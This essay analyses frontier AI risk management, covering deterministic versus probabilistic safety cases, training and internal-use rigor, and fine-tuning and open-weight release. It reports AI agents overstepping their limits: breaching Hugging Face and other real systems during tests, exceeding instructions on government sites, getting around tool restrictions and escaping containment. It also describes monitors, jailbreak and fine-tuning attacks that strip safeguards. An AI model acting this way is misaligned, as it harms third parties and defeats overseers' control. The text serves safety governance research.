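SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, argues for combining fixed ("deterministic") guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic analysis of the remaining risks. Its survey *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025) finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine the two.

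In a nuclear plant, the fixed part includes a list of accidents that the design must withstand even if a safety component fails at the same time. The operator can't remove an accident from the list merely by calculating that it is very unlikely. Probabilistic analysis covers combinations of failures that the list leaves out. The NRC's requirements for defense in depth and safety margins still apply when the calculated risk is small.

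SaferAI recommends the same combination for AI but sees a serious obstacle in that nobody can yet give such guarantees for a neural network. It therefore wants researchers to develop AI designs whose safety they can verify. Until they do, fixed requirements will probably work better for the equipment around a model than for the model itself. For example, an inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet, but can't check that a model will never help anyone make a weapon.

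The second column of the table below follows Anthropic's current policy. The other two illustrate how the proposals could be applied, though no regulator or developer has adopted them.

| Decision | Published argument | Fixed requirements | Combined approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a training run | No separate analysis, unless one of the two delay conditions applies | Approval before a large run begins; justified assumptions at each later test, or the run stops | An inspected barrier around the training and test systems; estimates of the remaining risks |
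| Internal deployment | For a model with significantly greater risks, a public analysis within 30 days of that finding | The same approval as for release, since the model can already do harm inside the company | No access for AI agents to the weights or monitoring systems; estimates of the sabotage still possible |
| Public API release | A public analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any already analyzed | Approval based on experiments that the regulator accepts | A set standard for blocking the gravest misuse; estimates for lesser harms such as ransomware |
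| Fine-tuning access | No separate analysis; noteworthy changes to safeguards appear in the next Risk Report | A new approval, since customers can alter the approved product | Evidence that customers can't train away the blocks on the gravest misuse; estimates for the rest |
| Open-weight release | No separate rule, but an argument that relied on protecting the weights from thieves would fail | Approval on evidence that holds without filters, monitoring or recall | Evidence that even a modified copy couldn't cause the gravest harms; estimates for the rest |

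Under the combined approach, somebody still has to decide which events are unacceptable. If the list is short, most decisions depend on the estimates that critics distrust, but a long list gives developers many requirements that nobody yet knows how to meet. The EU Code leaves a similar choice to developers, since each signatory sets the tiers it uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

### The limits hidden in words

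A company that refuses to set a numerical limit still has one in practice. Suppose the company in the ransomware example releases one model that would add 30 losses a year and another that would add 46, and calls both risks "low". It withholds a third that would add 80. Its limit is somewhere between 46 and 80. If it releases a fourth model the following year that would add 90, and calls that risk "low" too, it has either changed its limit or ignored it. An auditor would notice this at once if the company had a written limit of 50, but might miss it if the company had only written a separate argument for each of the four decisions.

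Verbal likelihoods also involve unstated arithmetic. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a hidden and dangerous tendency that shows up across a model's behavior, is "very unlikely". It bases this on four claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts from even odds and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. The combined probability is about 2% if the four lines of evidence are independent, but it stays near 20% if they all reflect the same evidence. "Very unlikely" fits 2% much better than 20%, so the conclusion depends on how far the evidence overlaps.

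Fixed requirements can also hide a numerical limit. Suppose a regulator approves a filter if 300 independent attacks on it all fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a filter that lets through 1% of attacks. If criminals make 10,000 similar attempts a year, about 100 could succeed. The regulator would have accepted that possibility without deciding that 100 was tolerable.

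Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a harder case, because the definition changed while the company was close to it. The threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration and had been difficult to define. The reason is sensible, but the change took effect one week before the cut-off date for the August report.

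METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the duty to get an outside review applies to reports on a model that crosses the threshold, so it isn't clear that the November 10 finding triggers it.

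Outside reviewers can catch some inconsistencies if they see enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgment about the evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

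Each company could partly remedy this by defining its terms in advance. For example, it could state that "low" means a yearly chance of catastrophe between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 (an illustration, not an existing proposal). The ranges needn't work as limits, since the company could still go ahead at "moderate" if it gave good reasons. But readers could then tell whether moving from "very low" to "low" meant a slight increase or a tenfold one, and whether two companies meant the same thing by the same word. MIRI's researchers would probably reply that the ranges make a guess seem more authoritative than it is. That is a real danger, although a bare "very low" from a large company also carries some authority and is harder to prove wrong.

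## Whether training and internal use need less rigor than release

A simple ranking of decisions by the rigor they need puts training and internal use at the bottom, because few people can reach the model and the company can switch it off. This works reasonably well for misuse. In the ransomware example, even deliberately pessimistic assumptions about stolen access or an employee's help added only about 23 losses a year. Critics reply that a model used inside the company often has fewer safeguards, wider permissions and less outside scrutiny than the version customers get. Limiting the number of people with access also matters much less if the harm starts with the model itself.

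### Fewer users, wider permissions

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the same weights can become quite different systems inside and outside a company. Customers get a version with filters and usage limits that refuses harmful requests. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The company may also let the model read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

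OpenAI supplied some of the best evidence for the critics. After the Hugging Face breach, it retested its earlier safeguards, and it believes that the ones protecting its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. The models that broke out were running without them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the safeguards to test the full extent of the models' hacking abilities.

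That was a sensible reason, and the EU Code's standard for tests calls for the same approach. But it means more rigorous analysis before release requires more work inside the company with capable, unprotected models. A ladder that requires thorough testing at tier 3 but only light analysis at tier 1 would increase this work without examining it.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI faced this question last summer. Its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and on August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That level calls for safeguards even during development.

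Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI described it on August 18.

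Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations about how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the models were aligned. It also set new security requirements for research work. Programs running untrusted code needed stronger isolation, and the network controls had to hold even if an attacker compromised any single part. OpenAI was also building automated attacks to test these barriers continuously.

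The announcement contained no estimate of how likely another breach was or how much damage it might do. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had become stricter, but they couldn't tell how strong the evidence had to be, because the announcement gave no pass mark for any of it. The list is still useful because it shows what a developer under pressure thought it needed to know before continuing a run.

Monitoring was expensive. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

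OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. The share of a whole training run would be smaller, because only part of the run's compute goes to inference. For example, if generating the model's attempts at tasks uses 60 of every 100 units of compute in a run, monitoring all of it would add 12 units, and monitoring only the half that involves tools would add six. For comparison, experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) put the compute cost of investigating the breach at between $4 million and $15 million.

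### After the restart

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but held back some smaller experimental runs. Within a month it paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced this pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Both events may have contributed.

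KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models by October 23, now with no internet access during frontier training. OpenAI had moved the work into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the attacking agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (software that isolates a running program) and new paths to the internet.

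The configuration error suggests that OpenAI gathered too little evidence in August, at least about containment. But the pauses support part of the case for lighter analysis. OpenAI stopped twice, fixed what it had found and started again, which it couldn't have done with published weights.

However, outsiders can't rely on knowing about a pause when it happens. On August 19, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). That pause had probably begun by August 19. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were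 a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable ones.

### Incidents during testing and internal use

Anthropic's most serious incidents also happened during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner built all four evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

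Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. In July, it found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident that dated from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

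In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately enabled internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

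Other incidents did less damage. OpenAI's agents found developer keys for a US Department of Education system and used them to gather data, all of it public. Other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

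How much this proves depends partly on why the models acted as they did. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found that Claude stayed focused on its assigned exercise, never hid its actions, and sometimes tried to stop. A model that believes it is in a simulation is less worrying than one that sets out to attack a stranger. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so correcting the model's mistaken belief wouldn't have been a sufficient safeguard.

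Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, and four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but neither is a general rate of misbehavior. The AISI runs combined a capable model, a hacking task, disabled safeguards and a live connection, whereas most of the 481 million transcripts probably lacked at least one of these. A useful risk model has to estimate how often these conditions occur together and what the AI model does when they do.

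Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 500 hacking evaluations a year and accidentally connects one percent of them to the internet. If the model attacks a real system in 20 percent of the connected runs, the company should expect one attack a year. If checking every connection beforehand cuts the error rate to 0.1 percent, it should expect one attack every ten years. Adding a monitor that stops 90 percent of attacks would reduce that to one every hundred years.

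The last step assumes that the monitor is running when the connection check fails. If staff turn the monitor off because they believe the test environment is sealed, the same mistaken belief removes both protections, and the figure returns to one in ten years. Something similar happened at both companies. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the test that led to the Hugging Face breach because it had underestimated the model, and Anthropic ran its models without the usual cyber safeguards in environments it wrongly thought were offline.

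Better engineering can make these mistakes rarer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, then ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched its recent evaluations of pre-release models and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test software to reach systems it shouldn't have. Models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes but hadn't compromised anything outside. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own software, but the four hacking incidents took place in environments a partner had built.

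### Gaps in the rules for internal use

Regulators have little chance of catching such problems themselves. Kwon and Casper examined the main US and EU rules as of January 2026 and found gaps in what the rules cover, when companies must reassess a system, and what regulators can find out.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively." It is unclear whether use by 30 engineers would count, or use by one automated agent with access to the whole codebase. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban noncompliant deployment only outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house might break the bill's other rules for years undetected.

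Internal systems also change between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine one that the company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company considered each adjustment too minor to report. Ten small changes to a reactor could also add up to a large one, but the NRC expects the operator to show their combined effect. California and New York receive only quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments, without the underlying test data.

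The EU has a similar gap in information. A company must give the AI Office a detailed report when it places a model on the market, but for a model it keeps internal, the main document is a high-level description of its procedures. Incident reports help after something has gone wrong. New York allows 72 hours for most of them and California allows 15 days, but neither deadline helps much if a company takes seven months to find the incident.

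Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where NRC inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The NRC's change-in-risk guidelines depend heavily on this access. An agency can more comfortably accept a rough estimate of a small change if its own staff can see how the plant is running.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU's rules apply to testing at all. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

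Kwon and Casper read both exclusions narrowly. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so Article 2(8) no longer applies to a model that a company relies on for its daily work. They think Article 2(6) is for cases such as models built to study safety, and shouldn't cover tools that speed up commercial product development. The argument needs one more step for general-purpose models, because the Act's main provision on scope mentions them only in connection with the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, treats such a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that has been put into service.

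That is a fairly good case for covering internal use, but a weaker one for covering testing. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and under evaluation, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "testing". The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the exemption means the law doesn't apply to such tests. Under the EU Code, companies are expected to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, but only for models that the Act already covers. Whether the Code applies during development therefore depends largely on when the Act starts to cover a model.

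The European Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. If the lawyers who favor a broad exemption are right, the EU's requirements would not cover the activity that produced the most serious incidents of 2026.

### What embedded assessors could verify

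In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these assessments examine at least three areas: whether monitoring covers the activity that matters and staff respond to the alerts, whether agents can get around their security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended throughout development.

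The evaluators could check many of the facts that a risk model for internal use depends on. The invented calculation above depends on a monitor that stops nine attacks in ten. An evaluator could find out which runs the monitor covers, stage some attacks, and see whether anyone responds. The biological weapons filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms were off for nearly a year, and an evaluator who sampled traffic from those platforms would have had a fair chance of noticing.

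The first attempts were useful but small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

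Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to raise serious concerns with the board. They also want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but an annual audit would miss most of a training run that starts and finishes between audits.

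Embedded evaluators can't remove all the uncertainty. They can confirm that an environment is offline today, but they can't be sure what a model will be able to do after another month of training.

### Checkpoints in a training run

A company can test a finished model before deciding whether to release it through an API, but a model in training changes while the analysis is under way. If the developer assigns the training run to a tier based on the model's abilities on the first day, that tier may be wrong by the last. The developer has to forecast what the model will be able to do and compare the forecast with test results at set checkpoints.

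Suppose a run lasts 64 days at a steady pace, and the developer tests the model each time training compute doubles. The test measures how often the model can break out of a practice environment. The developer has decided that a success rate of 50 percent calls for much stronger containment. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Day | Share of the run completed | Success rate | Days until the next test |
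| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12.5% | 5% | 8 |
| 16 | 25% | 12% | 16 |
| 32 | 50% | 28% | 32 |
| 64 | 100% | Forecast: 51% | None |

The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, have multiplied by about 2.7 with each doubling of compute. If that continues, the model's success rate will pass the 50 percent limit shortly before the run ends. The developer therefore has to strengthen containment on day 32, when the measured rate is 28 percent. If it waits for a test result above the limit, the model will already have exceeded it for some time.

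The forecast is also uncertain. If the odds only double in the second half, the final rate will be 44 percent and the model will never reach the limit. If they quadruple, the rate will be 61 percent, and the model will pass the limit around day 51, almost two weeks before the next test. The range includes the limit, so under the procedure described earlier, the developer should either do more analysis or narrow the decision, for example by approving the run only until day 40.

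Models often improve by roughly similar steps as compute doubles, which is a reason to test at each doubling. But the last doubling takes half of the run, so the longest gap between tests comes when the model is most capable. In reinforcement learning, the model may be running code throughout that gap. A developer could avoid such a long gap by testing at every doubling or every week, whichever comes first, and also whenever it gives the model new tools.

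Thorough tests may take too long to inform decisions during a training run. If the developer starts a full evaluation on day 32 and needs the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, the results will arrive around day 60. By then the model will have had almost twice as much training as the version tested. The developer can pause the run until the results arrive, or do the thorough work before the run and use quick tests during it.

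Doing the thorough work beforehand is usually better. The developer would analyze containment for the most capable model the run could plausibly produce, then use the checkpoints to confirm that the real model stays within that forecast. If a result exceeded the forecast range, the developer would pause the run and redo the analysis before continuing. Smaller runs can help with the forecast, as OpenAI's did in August, although they may not reveal an ability that appears only at full scale.

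### When a light analysis is enough

Training and internal use involve fewer scenarios than a public release, so the analysis can be narrower. A company doesn't need to estimate how often people open phishing emails before its engineers use the model to fix a bug. But the incidents of 2026 give no reason to accept weaker evidence about containment, monitoring or the model's own behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, similarly emphasizes different protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

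The conditions below are an illustrative proposal that no regulator or developer has adopted. A light analysis would require every condition in the middle column, and any single condition in the right-hand column would rule it out.

| Subject | What would justify a light analysis | What would rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's abilities | Even the top of the forecast is below a model that the company has already analyzed thoroughly | The company can't rule out that the model could break through its containment |
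| Connections and permissions | The environment has no route to outside systems, and someone who didn't build it has tested that | The model has live internet access, working passwords, or control over training or monitoring systems |
| Monitoring | Monitors cover the whole activity, and staff have shown that they can stop it quickly | Nobody has checked that the monitors are on |
| Past surprises | Recent forecasts and containment tests have held up | A recent incident contradicted the analysis, and the company hasn't fixed the cause |

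A company training a small model offline, much less capable than its earlier ones, could probably meet all four conditions with a few pages of reasoning and a list of results that would lead it to stop the run. OpenAI couldn't have met them for Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical ability, was still moving research work into safer environments, and had just learned that its monitoring had missed a breach.

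Ordinary internal use of a frontier model would often not qualify for a light analysis, because staff want agents that have permission to change code and reach the internet. A company could still justify a light analysis for some of that work by limiting what the agents can access. Before granting agents permission to change code and reach the internet, it should have evidence about containment and monitoring at least as good as the evidence it would need to offer the model through an API.

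## Whether rigor should rise from API release to fine-tuning access to open weights

Evidence that is good enough for an API release may be too weak for fine-tuning access or open weights, because the developer keeps less control at each step and can't take published weights back. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this irreversibility makes everything a developer does before an open release more important.

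Critics reply that losing control matters only if the release gives people something they couldn't already download.

### What each step removes from the risk model

When a developer loses control of an AI model, the risk analyst can rely on fewer safeguards and has to count harm over a longer period. The table below is an illustrative proposal that no regulator or developer has adopted. In it, "credit" means the analyst may let a safeguard lower the risk estimate.

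| Input | Public API | Fine-tuning access | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals trained into the model | Credit, as far as attack tests support it | Credit only if they survive fine-tuning tests | None, unless they survive a well-funded attacker |
| Filters on requests and replies | Credit | Credit, after tests on altered versions | None |
| Screening of customers' training data | Doesn't apply | Credit, as far as attack tests support it | None |
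| Monitoring and closing accounts | Credit | Credit | None |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Credit | Credit, up to the amount of further training tested | The same, but tested with a larger attacker's budget |
| Period over which harm counts | Until the company would notice and withdraw the model | Until it would notice and delete the altered versions | As long as people find the copies useful |

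Suppose the company in the ransomware example opens an API with its malware filter, which holds the chance of obtaining working malware at 0.6. The release adds 31 losses a year. If altered versions of the model get a little more past the filter and the figure rises to 0.7, fine-tuning access adds 38. With published weights there is no filter, and a group could also train its copy to write better malware. At 0.9, the release adds 53. (The last two probabilities are invented, like the rest of the example.)

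The yearly harm rises by about 70 percent from API release to open weights. How long the harm lasts makes a much bigger difference. If the company notices the harm and withdraws the model after three months, API release adds about 8 losses in total and fine-tuning access adds about 10. If criminals use their copies of the weights for three years, open release adds 158.

The three-month figure is an assumption about the company's monitoring and could easily be wrong. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for some of its traffic for nearly a year. If this company also took a year to notice a problem, its API release would add 31 losses instead of 8. An API release therefore needs good evidence about filters, monitoring and response times. These don't matter for an open-weight release, so its analysis is simpler in that respect, although the estimated losses are usually higher.

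### Safeguards on a hosted model

Safeguards on hosted models vary widely. SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, and to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. But the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any subject, in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model will refuse harmful requests just because it is behind an API, though the developer of a hosted model can patch a jailbreak after someone reports it.

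Fine-tuning access gives users another way around the refusals. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual protection: the provider runs classifiers over a customer's training data and rejects the data if they flag too much of it. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could entirely remove the safeguards from the strongest fine-tunable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, despite their screening. The paper concludes that anyone who deploys a fine-tunable model is also deploying its "evil twin", a version without the safeguards.

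A smaller test was more encouraging. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated some of its experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, and the results suggested that OpenAI had built protections into its fine-tuning service. The job log also showed a safety evaluation. However, the test couldn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on safety because OpenAI didn't disclose how the service trained the model.

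These results are more than a year old, and providers may well have improved their screening since. The "evil twin" comparison also goes too far for a risk model, because the altered version still runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can filter its replies, monitor how customers use it and delete it. The evidence supports giving little credit to a fine-tunable model's refusals until tests show that they last, but it doesn't support ignoring the safeguards around the model.

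### Refusals after the weights are public

The most systematic evidence on open weights comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers searched for the settings that most weakened the model's safeguards while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. They then scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the reply was.

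Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five had extra defenses, and the most effective defense lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the model with that defense got only about 18 percent on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version. Early trials with two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, produced worst scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so size doesn't seem to help. Even training on harmless data weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a business can weaken them unintentionally when it adapts a model to its own work.

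A high score shows that the model will try to help, but it doesn't measure whether that help would work. A small model might agree to write ransomware and produce a program that crashes. The results therefore justify no longer counting refusals as a safeguard in an open-weight risk model, but the developer still has to measure how well the malware would work.

Defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack, limited in length and in its share of harmful data. After tuning, one defense cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A company that hosts fine-tuning can impose such limits on its customers, but not on someone with a copy of the weights, so the same defense could reasonably earn some credit for fine-tuning access and none for an open release.

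Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that criminals don't need the skill to alter a model themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and republish the result for ordinary users to download. If 20 teams were capable of this and each independently had a 10 percent chance of doing it, the chance that at least one did would be 88 percent. Hardware is a better obstacle than lack of skill because, as Tse and colleagues also note, running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power as well as expertise. For those models, the risk therefore lies mostly with well-resourced groups.

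### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. Even the more elaborate filtering method took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

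The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This was over ten times better than the methods developers apply after training. It still isn't much training, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce.

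The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, and no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both supplied the information and retrained the model. The tests used small models and harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge.

Filtering would probably do less for the ransomware example. It seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, whereas writing malware depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. Partial filtering may not achieve much either. OpenAI cut several of the biology datasets for its open-weight model gpt-oss by about half and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

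Filtering is one of the few safeguards an analyst could still credit after an open release. But the developer would have to show that the specific model it wants to publish lacks the knowledge the filtering was meant to remove, and state how much further training it has tested.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out whether the most capable attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

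Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to train copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They removed the model's refusals almost completely without harming its other abilities.

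The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in both biology and hacking, and with three open models from other companies. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four main benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. In hacking, o3 matched or beat it on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other open models already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

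OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High even after this training, and Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small.

They acknowledged weaknesses in that judgment, which bias it in different directions. They didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get and overstated the risk gpt-oss would add. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also compared the models only on test scores, although a model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune could add more risk than an equally capable rival.

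The choice of baseline mattered too. In the biology tests, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, reasoning that attackers could get similar help by jailbreaking the public version. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers already had less help available than this comparison implies, and gpt-oss added more.

This was far better evidence for a release than counting refusals in the published version, which is how earlier open-weight releases had often estimated harm. It still wasn't a full risk model, because nobody estimated how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed. Bounding the capability was enough here because the result fell below High. The same method would be much less reassuring for a model near the 2026 frontier, now that OpenAI rates its own Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

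### When comparable weights are already public

The opposing case depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, but the lag has since shrunk. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in overall ability between January and May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months for two leading open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, also cost about half as much to run as the closed models it matched. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

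A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

These figures help a developer whose model is weaker than existing open ones, since people who want to misuse it can already download something better. They also help a frontier developer to some extent. If the company in the ransomware example expects somebody else to publish equally good weights in 4 to 7 months, it could count only the harm before then, so its open release would add 18 to 31 losses instead of 158. But that relies on forecasting what other companies will do, and those companies may be making the same calculation about this one.

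Openness also has benefits. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, which needs direct access to a model's parameters. Organizations can run an open model on private data without sending that data to a provider, and can adapt the model to languages and tasks that large companies neglect. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more.

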